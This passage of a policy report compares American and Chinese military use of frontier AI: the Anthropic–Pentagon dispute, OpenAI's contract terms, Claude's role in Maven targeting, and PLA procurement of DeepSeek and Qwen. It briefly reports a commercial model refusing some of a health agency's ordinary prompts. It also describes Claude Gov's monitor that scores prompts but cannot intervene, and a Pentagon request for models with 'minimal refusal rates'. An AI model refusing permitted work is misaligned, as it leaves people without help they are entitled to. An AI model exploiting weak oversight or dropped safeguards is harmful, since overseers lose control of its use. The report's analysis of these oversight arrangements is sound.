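Chinese commentary on Anthropic often came close to the coercive version of this argument. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* surveyed official and semi-official media and social media. It found commentators asking how anyone could trust American AI if the government can compel access to it, a question American officials have long asked about Chinese technology. The researcher Gao Lingyun said that "national security" had become a political tool for making companies serve Washington's interests. The Atlantic Council cautions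 that it suits Beijing to make American AI governance look chaotic, but considers the contradiction real.

Some of this commentary implies that Chinese companies have no more freedom than Anthropic. The business outlet TMTPost wrote that there had never been a "neutral zone" in the race for advanced AI and that idealists like Anthropic would be crushed. In ChinaTalk's reading, many Chinese observers think their country settled years ago whether commercial AI companies could limit military use, since nobody there pretended they could. If those observers are right, they support the functional version, but they also concede much of what American critics say about China.

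Zhang Aoran's analysis for CGAIG distinguishes the two systems more carefully. Zhang writes that the United States links commercial models, cloud platforms and chip companies to military needs, while China relies more on state planning, military-civil fusion and centralised defense procurement. Despite these institutional differences, both countries are, in Zhang's view, pursuing faster decisions and face similar risks over human control and accountability.

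### What a right to object is worth

Critics of the convergence argument say the two countries' institutions differ even if their aims are similar, because an American company can object in public and take its government to court. Vox strongly emphasized the comparison with China but noted that Anthropic could voice its opposition freely and planned to sue, which it called unthinkable for a Chinese company in the same position. On PTT, a Taiwanese online forum, one user asked whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would dare tell the PLA what it could and could not do with his model. The question is rhetorical, but proponents of the convergence argument would still have to answer it.

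BISI's *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic* asserts that fusion meets "no equivalent corporate resistance" in China. Chinese companies might also resist out of public view, or might not have had occasion to resist. Resistance on the American side is easier to check, since Anthropic went to court over its designation. Zhang notes in an analysis for CGAIG that the case lets judges consider whether the government can override a supplier's policies on national security grounds.

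Those who argue for convergence reply that a right to object is worth less if the government excludes a company for using it and competitors accept the terms. Duffy makes the point about exclusion in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, using OpenAI's deal as the example. OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, and added, "We don't expect that to happen." Duffy points out that walking away is the only way to enforce such terms, and that Anthropic had also assumed it was free to walk away.

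Competition further weakens a company's refusal. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the Pentagon's move against Anthropic. Zhang argues that using several suppliers at once weakens each company's ability to enforce its usage policy. BISI expects a two-tier market in which companies that accept the Pentagon's terms get the defense business and the rest do not. On this account, the military gets frontier AI even if one company objects, and the objection mainly affects which company supplies it.

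This reply explains what the state can obtain better than it explains what happens to the company. A company with millions of civilian customers can survive losing one military customer. Schneier on Security suggests that Anthropic's public stance may well be worth the lost contracts, and Vox reported that Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store the weekend after the break.

Anthropic might not survive if the exclusion spread to its other business. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which would have affected many of its customers and suppliers. Duffy argues that neither of the laws Hegseth might have relied on authorises such a broad ban. The value of an American company's right to object therefore depends heavily on whether courts limit the punishment to government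 contracts.

### The same demand under different limits

An intermediate position holds that the two states want the same thing from AI developers but differ in what they may do to a developer that refuses. Kania comes close to this position in The Strategy Bridge. She describes military-civil fusion as "neither as unique nor as complete" as Americans often suggest, and finds that not all Chinese technology companies are eager to work with the PLA. But she thinks it unlikely that they could refuse or resist as American companies can. In her view, Beijing could probably take technology by force, but has reason to hold back because doing so too readily would have harmful side effects.

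Kania also observed in 2019 that, based on public information, some leading Chinese technology companies seemed less directly involved in defense than their American counterparts. Baidu was a notable exception, having set up a joint laboratory with a state-owned defense conglomerate. If the pattern still holds, American developers could have both closer military ties than Chinese developers and more freedom to refuse military work. Counting contracts would then be a poor way to tell whether the two systems are fundamentally different.

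Kania sees no clear reason for Washington to copy a state-driven system in full, and counts American companies' freedom to choose whether to work with the military among the country's main advantages. By contrast, *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article, argues that American procurement cannot match the pace at which China adapts through fusion.

The intermediate position depends on legal limits working in practice. American officials can threaten a company with a penalty that a court later finds unlawful, and the company may lose customers while it waits for the ruling. If courts act in time and the government obeys them, the American company has a protection that its Chinese counterpart lacks, according to Kania. But the two systems differ only in degree if the courts act too late to save a company that refuses. The difference would also shrink if a Chinese developer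 turned down the PLA and kept its business.

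## What American developers supply to the military, and on what terms

In little more than a year, three large American developers dropped or loosened rules that restricted military use of their models. OpenAI's terms of service explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* also dates the change to 2024. In November 2024 Meta, whose Llama models anyone can download, exempted American defense agencies and their contractors from its own ban on military use. In February 2025 Google withdrew a 2018 promise not to work on certain kinds of surveillance or on technologies meant mainly to injure people. It had made that promise after employee protests led it to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program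 for bringing AI to the armed forces.

Nothing on the public record suggests that the government ordered these changes. They came before the Pentagon began to insist on an any-lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets it use a model for any lawful purpose without further limits set by the developer. They are therefore better evidence of consent than anything the companies signed after February 2026, when they had seen what happened to Anthropic. The early work was modest. Fortune (2024) reported that in late 2024 much of the military's generative AI work still seemed to consist of small projects and tests.

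### Partners and reservists

Developers reached the military partly through defense companies that already had customers there. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to a customer's own data. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes Anthropic as the first frontier developer on such networks. In December 2024, OpenAI and Anduril said they would work together on defenses against drones.

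In this kind of partnership, the military gets the developer's model through another company. Military staff used Claude inside Palantir's software, and the companies running such platforms were the ones that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, including Meta's Andrew Bosworth and OpenAI's Kevin Weil, as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve to give part-time advice on technology. The commissions did not oblige Meta or OpenAI to supply anything, so they do not count as defense engagement by a developer, but they show how comfortable senior people in the industry had become with military service.

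### The July 2025 agreements

CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each with a "$200M ceiling". A ceiling limits what the Pentagon may order but does not oblige it to order anything. The Army's much larger agreements with the developers' partners work the same way. The Army capped a ten-year agreement with Palantir at $10 billion and one with Anduril at $20 billion, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon's New Defense-Tech Order* (2026). Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, said of its deal, "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle."

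The four AI agreements run for two years, according to the technology news site The Decoder. CDAO said the companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, but it gave few details. The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted.

The documents describe prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Besides providing access to their models, all four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and join it in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. They also agreed to forecast the risks that their future models might pose. Google was to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. In return, the Pentagon could give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats,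 and its plans for adopting AI.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they forecast the risks of their own products. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the contracts' mention of refining models for "autonomous systems" casts doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later said they had placed on autonomous weapons. The phrase only partly supports her view, because an autonomous system can be an unarmed vehicle or a piece of software, and the redactions hide what the companies built. But the documents do show that all four companies accepted work on autonomy months before it became a public dispute.

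The Pentagon now has a quicker way to buy AI through a programme called Tradewinds, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026), which summarises a Wired investigation. A company submits a video of up to five minutes, and if a panel accepts it, officials can buy the product without holding a new competition, sometimes in less than a week. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all take part, though none has confirmed using the programme for its current contracts.

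The Pentagon's requests through Tradewinds have changed. Under the Biden administration, it asked for products that promoted a culture of responsible AI. In 2026 it asked for technology that makes forces more lethal and for AI agents that help select targets. According to the same article, the Pentagon can put up to $500 million into a single agreement of this type without notifying Congress, well above the ceiling of each July 2025 award.

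### How Claude Gov works

The fullest public description of a government model variant comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its supply-chain risk designation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026) describes how Claude Gov works. Much of the description rests on evidence that Anthropic submitted. The government did not contest that evidence, though it had good reason to, and it backed away from its earlier argument that Anthropic might have a backdoor into deployed models.

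American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, software monitors use for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and users accept a usage policy.

Claude Gov has only some of this protection. Its monitor scores prompts for risk but cannot block requests or change the model's behavior, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Claude Gov's usage policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. As of January 2026, it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

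The version a customer uses affects what it can do with the model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its contractors to make the model usable for the agency's work.

Anthropic's control over Claude Gov ends when it delivers the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each model before approving it, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests. A deployed model does not keep learning or change by itself. Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before replacing the old one.

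The two prohibitions were therefore promises that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. This undermines the Pentagon's stated fear that the company could disable Claude during an operation. It also means Anthropic could not have known whether the Pentagon was complying unless somebody told it.

The court found no sign that the Pentagon regarded these limits as a security problem before the dispute. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The military accepted Anthropic's terms for about two years, even if the company could not police them.

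### The any-lawful-use rule

The Pentagon changed its position in the fall of 2025. When it began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, it told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead of applying its usage policy, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule. His memorandum, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), requires "any lawful use" language in every contract through which the department buys AI services. The requirement appears under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Officials had 180 days, or until early July, to carry it out, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by a company that resells software to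 the government.

The Pentagon issued the memorandum and two others that day to set what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls an "AI-first" agenda. Carahsoft's summary also lists a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. Infobae reported that one project in the strategy, Agent Network, would use AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to executing the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

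An any-lawful-use clause leaves the law and the Pentagon's own policies as the only limits, and these permit more than people might expect. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander can assess the situation and launch a weapon that then selects and attacks targets on its own, without anyone approving each one, provided that the weapon has passed the required reviews.

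Anthropic thinks the law on surveillance also has gaps. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The clause would therefore have let the military lawfully use AI in the two areas that Anthropic wanted to keep off limits. The Pentagon could reply that Congress, not a supplier, should fill any gaps.

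By mid-February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing all four of its July 2025 suppliers to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic refused, and on February 27 the government announced that it would stop using the company's models. But the two sides kept exchanging draft contract language until March 4.

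### OpenAI's published terms

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon covering the use of its system on classified networks. A day later it published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The published passage begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI nevertheless says it has three red lines: the system may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system.

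OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's did. The table compares OpenAI's account of its terms with the court's description of Claude Gov.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Policy prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | The system may not "independently direct" weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
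| Surveillance | Policy prohibits mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Safeguards in use | A monitor records risk scores but cannot intervene | OpenAI runs and updates its own safeguards, including classifiers that check how people use the model |
| What the developer can check | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Whether the Pentagon respects the red lines, according to OpenAI |

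OpenAI's wording is weaker than Anthropic's. It restricts autonomous weapons only where existing rules already require human control, and the Pentagon's directive requires human judgment but doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Read literally, the clause adds little to the law. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the terms. But the published passage gives a date only for the weapons directive and elsewhere mentions "applicable law" and "Department policy" without dates, so it is open to dispute whether later changes to those would apply.

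The technical safeguards are stronger, if they work as OpenAI describes. The company keeps control of its safeguards and provides the model only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is convincing for a drone that has to operate after losing its radio link, but less convincing for a weapon that receives its targets from a model in a data centre.

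OpenAI's terms also changed after it signed. The first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2 OpenAI announced an addition prohibiting deliberate tracking, including tracking that uses personal data bought from commercial sellers. It also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement. Because the new language is limited by the words "intentionally" and "deliberate," it still doesn't settle what happens when the military gathers information about Americans while looking for something else.

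One document raises doubts about OpenAI's statement that it does not supply models with their guardrails off. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of the contract that promises "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft from the Pentagon and that it rejected the language. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation and said the correct version would follow. The Pentagon says the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

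The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, but the conflicting statements came from the government's own lawyer. There is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, since both OpenAI's denial and the document point to such a request. It is unknown whether OpenAI agreed to anything similar. The February 27 contract has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government has redacted all of that section's text.

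That contract also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including with combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region. In July, OpenAI published principles that repeat its three red lines and apply them to its existing Pentagon work. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its role was to help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone".

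### Google, xAI and the May agreements

Google and xAI have told the public less. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil and that by January 2026 the Pentagon planned to use xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Shortly after the Iran war began, xAI and OpenAI had both signed contracts for classified work, but neither company's models were ready, according to thezvi's blog post *A Tale of Three Contracts*. Claude was still the only frontier model in use on classified networks.

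The Intercept found a section called "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February contract, with its contents redacted, but no such section in the documents on Google or xAI. Their agreements may still include one, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks. The Intercept was therefore comparing OpenAI's newest agreement with its rivals' older ones.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced the wider group of agreements for classified networks. The eight companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. The Pentagon announced Oracle's agreement a few hours after the others. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available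 or what it would pay.

Among the companies in the announcement, Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, while Nvidia and Reflection, which make open-weight models, were new to such work, according to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. OpenAI told AP that its part was the agreement it had already announced. The announcement therefore added fewer than eight new suppliers of frontier AI.

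The Pentagon described the purpose of the deals as "lawful operational use" (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). But a person familiar with one of the agreements told AP that it calls for human oversight when AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. If this is accurate, the Pentagon was willing to write such assurances into a contract with a company it trusted. The source did not give AP the exact text, and the "human oversight" term may require no more than the directive already does.

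Emil Michael said that the Pentagon had wanted several suppliers because relying on one had been irresponsible. But the government still wants Anthropic's technology. Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using the company's Mythos model, which has strong cyber capabilities.

The unclassified side has grown faster. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The platform offers special government versions, which about 3 million military and civilian staff can use (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

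GenAI.mil grew from the 1.3 million users that the Pentagon reported in May to almost 1.7 million by July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that more than 2 million people used the platform in a single week in September. The May figure counted everyone who had used it since its launch, so regular use has probably grown by even more than the difference between these figures. They don't measure how much of the use goes beyond office work.

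### What Claude did in Venezuela and Iran

The two best-documented operational uses of a frontier model both involve Claude. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that US forces used it in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) summarises one of these reports, in which the Wall Street Journal said AI-enabled targeting helped bomb several sites in Caracas. Anthropic declined to comment on any particular operation.

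According to the report, Anthropic's guidelines forbid using Claude to facilitate violence. But the military was under a looser policy than the public, so the raid did not necessarily break Anthropic's terms. thezvi wrote that the company had no objection to it.

In the Iran war, the Maven Smart System, which had Claude integrated into it, helped US forces strike 1,000 targets in a day. According to Asia Times, Noor Hammad of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a defense research institute in London, wrote that the system processed surveillance data, satellite imagery and radar to detect threats and rank targets. Hammad was describing the whole system, most of which is not Claude.

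Maven Smart System is Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting, which grew out of the project that Google left in 2018. It combines data from many sources on one map. It uses computer-vision models, which Anthropic does not make, to find possible targets in drone and satellite images. A separate algorithm suggests and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike a target, taking account of distance, time and fuel. An operator can then order the strike and watch the result without leaving the software, according to CSIS.

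Adding a language model lets users ask questions in ordinary words. The model can also look for patterns across thousands of the vision models' detections, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. Palantir's tools include assistants that answer questions about documents and data. CSIS bases part of this description on Palantir's documentation and demonstrations, which are better evidence of what the software can do than of how officers used it in Iran.

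Accounts of Claude's importance differ. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls it an add-on that helps the other parts work together and does not directly recommend targets. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), reported that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* goes further, saying that merging Claude with Maven gave commanders better targeting options and that the combined system can list targets and rank them by strategic importance.

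Evidence from before Claude's arrival supports one of Defense One's points, that Maven could speed up targeting without Claude. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. Palantir did not announce its partnership with Anthropic until November 2024.

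Claude may still have made a large difference. An anonymous intelligence official quoted by CSIS estimated that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. A tool that helps analysts sort detections and compare plans also does more than provide an interface, even if another model found the target first. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautions that the details of how US forces used Maven in Iran remain unclear, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 1,000 targets Claude affected.

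Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final decision on strikes, according to a moderator at a Council on Foreign Relations event. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the Pentagon had put Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Neither point shows how carefully people checked the system's output.

A strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 175 people, according to Defense One. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that analysts had relied on old intelligence and missed that the building no longer belonged to a neighbouring military base. No published evidence ties the mistake to Claude. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike, he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic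 cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models.

### Consent, and what the redactions hide

American developers willingly took on military work, including work close to combat. Even Anthropic let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and kept supplying it during the Iran war, after the government had announced that it would end the relationship. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned only two uses, not support for warfare in general.

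Until late 2025, a developer could write its own prohibitions into a military agreement. Since the January memorandum, the Pentagon has insisted that agreements start from permitting any lawful use, and developers have bargained for additional assurances. OpenAI obtained tighter wording on surveillance within days of signing, so the terms were open to negotiation. But this bargaining took place after the Pentagon had made an example of a competitor, and a company in that position may accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

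Further disclosures could change this assessment, most of all the redacted oversight section of OpenAI's contract. If that section lets OpenAI block a prohibited use on a classified network, OpenAI has a power over its military customer that Anthropic never had. If it provides only for reports and meetings, OpenAI's red lines depend on the Pentagon's good faith, much as Anthropic's did. The text on Mission Models would show whether OpenAI also agreed to make its models refuse less often.

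The contracts that Google and xAI signed for classified networks would show whether OpenAI's terms are typical. If those contracts contain similar limits, the any-lawful-use rule is less strict in practice than Hegseth's memorandum suggests. If they contain no such limits, the Pentagon can give another supplier the work that OpenAI's safeguards would block.

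## What is known of Chinese developers' work for the military

The best evidence of who supplies the PLA with AI comes from the procurement notices its units post online. A unit posts a request when it wants to buy something, and often posts an award notice once it has chosen a supplier. The request shows only what the unit wanted, but the award notice names the supplier, so it can show that a particular company agreed to do military work. American officials have also accused several developers of helping the PLA, mostly without publishing their evidence.

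### The Georgetown study of award notices

McFaul and colleagues gathered 2,857 award notices for AI-related purchases that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched for hundreds of Chinese keywords, then classified the results both by the words in each project's title and by using an OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, with their definition of an AI-related purchase. A person settled disagreements between the two methods. They also used the model to extract the winner, bidders and price from each notice, and checked some of the output by hand.

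Their definition covers much more than the kind of AI that frontier developers make. It includes data collection and labelling, and hardware that may run AI, such as autonomous vehicles and specialised chips, but not medical systems. For example, most of the 12 contracts that the drone maker JOUAV won were for drones and related technology.

In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, counting subsidiaries' contracts under their parent companies. Of these, 243 were nontraditional vendors, the study's term for suppliers that do not report being state-owned. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

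The state-owned companies, however, won $242.9 million in contracts, compared with $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors and $43.4 million for the research institutions. The state-owned companies' average contract was worth $747,340, more than four times the nontraditional vendors' average of $170,048. More than a fifth of the contracts in both groups gave no price, so the true totals are higher.

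Established defense suppliers were still the most successful at winning contracts. Eleven of the top fifteen organisations were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defense sector. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned conglomerate, won 90 contracts.

The PLA increased its AI purchases, publishing 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is an increase of about 20%, although the study reports 16%. The total value of the awards rose from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The researchers could not compare whole years because they lacked a set of notices from the first four months of 2023.

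The study leaves out classified purchases and relies on what companies publish about their owners. The researchers think many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker they count in this group, took large investments from two regional governments, and its founder came from a state-owned aircraft design institute. It sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

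The company, the product and the military customer are all known in Tengden's case, but the researchers describe no similar case for a frontier developer. The winners they discuss do not include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot or SenseTime. Only five of the 338 repeat winners are headquartered in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

A frontier developer could still have won a contract or two. The researchers did not classify the more than 1,200 organisations that won only one contract. The data also end in December 2024, a few weeks before DeepSeek's reasoning model made the company famous, so they can show very little about DeepSeek.

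### iFlytek and its former subsidiary

The closest case in the study is iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor. Its work for the PLA included a speech processing and translation system and decision-support software. This work is close to the specialities of iFlytek, an AI company known for speech recognition and translation that now also trains large language models.

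Whether the contracts count as iFlytek's own military work is open to dispute. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in it. But McFaul and colleagues found that the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership were iFlytek executives. They treat this as a sign of continuing links, but classify iFlytek Digital as a separate vendor because it reports no affiliation with a state-owned company or research institution.

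iFlytek had formally sold the business before the PLA awarded any of these contracts, though its executives may still have profited from them. Neither point establishes whose technology the PLA received. If iFlytek Digital built its systems on iFlytek's models under licence, iFlytek was supplying the PLA through another company, much as Anthropic supplied the Pentagon through Palantir. A licence agreement would therefore be better evidence of iFlytek's role than the share register.

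In October 2019, the US Commerce Department added iFlytek to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The listing followed the company's work on state surveillance in Xinjiang, Tibet and elsewhere. It is good evidence that iFlytek served China's security agencies, but not that it served the PLA.

### Requests for models by name

Research on later purchases relies mainly on the PLA's published requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 of these requests from 2023 and 2024 and found none for major weapons systems. The PLA especially wanted bids from companies that had not worked with it before.

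PLA units have since begun to request particular commercial models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) described several of these requests. Two House committees reported more in November 2026, in a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarised the committees' findings from military purchasing records.

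| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models it specified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models to run and adapt on a military office network | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems | DeepSeek and other large models | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | McFaul and Bresnick |
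| August 2025 | A system for translation, document drafting, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen and DeepSeek | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models | IANS |

Some of the intended uses are plainly military. The cyber range had to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick also found requests to use DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack" systems. But a request does not show that the PLA received a working system, and the House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek.

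In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. These documents are a tiny share of the notices on a platform that carries around 25,000 a day.

Private companies won most of the contracts for these tools. Of the winners, Cheung and Lau describe Shanxi 100 Trust in the most detail. It is a hardware company that is eligible for classified projects and builds its computing systems mainly around Huawei's chips. Its defense contracts were all for AI hardware. A PLA unit can therefore run DeepSeek's model on a machine bought from another company, without DeepSeek's involvement.

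According to IANS, Airbnb told the House committees' investigation that it runs customised Qwen models for customer support on infrastructure in the United States. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both said they had neither paid a Chinese model developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one. The PLA could likewise build on Qwen without dealing with Alibaba.

Chinese military researchers have also used American models. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA and China's defense industry had very likely built intelligence tools with models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba.

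Reuters later reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found specific examples, which NDTV published in *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run inside military networks. Researchers at North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for monitoring social media. Anthropic says it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China.

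These examples do not make OpenAI or Anthropic suppliers to the PLA, nor does the PLA's use of open Chinese models make their developers suppliers. A Chinese developer might welcome such use more than Anthropic would, but showing that would require separate evidence.

### The White House memorandum on Alibaba

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that a White House national security memorandum accused Alibaba of providing technical support for Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. This accusation goes beyond use of the company's open models. The memo included declassified top-secret intelligence, according to The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*.

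According to AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025), a White House memo accused Alibaba of giving the Chinese authorities and the PLA customer data, including IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records. Barchart's *White House Memo Alleges Alibaba Aided Chinese Military Cyber Operations* reports that the memo also alleged that Alibaba provided AI services to the PLA and that its employees passed on knowledge of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the maker has not yet fixed.

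Alibaba told AFP that the report was "completely false". It also questioned the motives for the leak and called it a malicious effort to undermine President Trump's trade deal, according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House says Alibaba helping Chinese military target US, FT reports* (2025). Barchart dates the memo to November 1, shortly after Trump met Xi in South Korea. The timing fits Alibaba's suspicion about the leak but has no bearing on whether the intelligence is correct.

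Of these accusations, only the claim about AI services would, if true, make Alibaba a supplier of AI to the military, and the press accounts do not identify the product or the unit said to have received it. Giving customer data to the PLA would be a serious form of defense engagement but would not involve Alibaba's AI models. Employees who disclosed software flaws might have acted without the company's approval.

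The press accounts also all rely on one Financial Times report, and the newspaper said it could not independently verify the claims. The memo gave no details of the targets, according to Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025). Intelligence agencies may well know of dealings that would never appear in a public tender, so the accusation deserves more weight than a guess based on Alibaba's connections. But outsiders cannot examine the evidence behind it. More may come out in Alibaba's lawsuit over its Pentagon listing.

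Moolenaar drew a broader conclusion in a statement from the House Select Committee on China (2025), saying Alibaba "has no choice" but to give the party sensitive data and information about security flaws. The memo, as reported, does not address whether Alibaba could have refused.

### What American officials have said about DeepSeek

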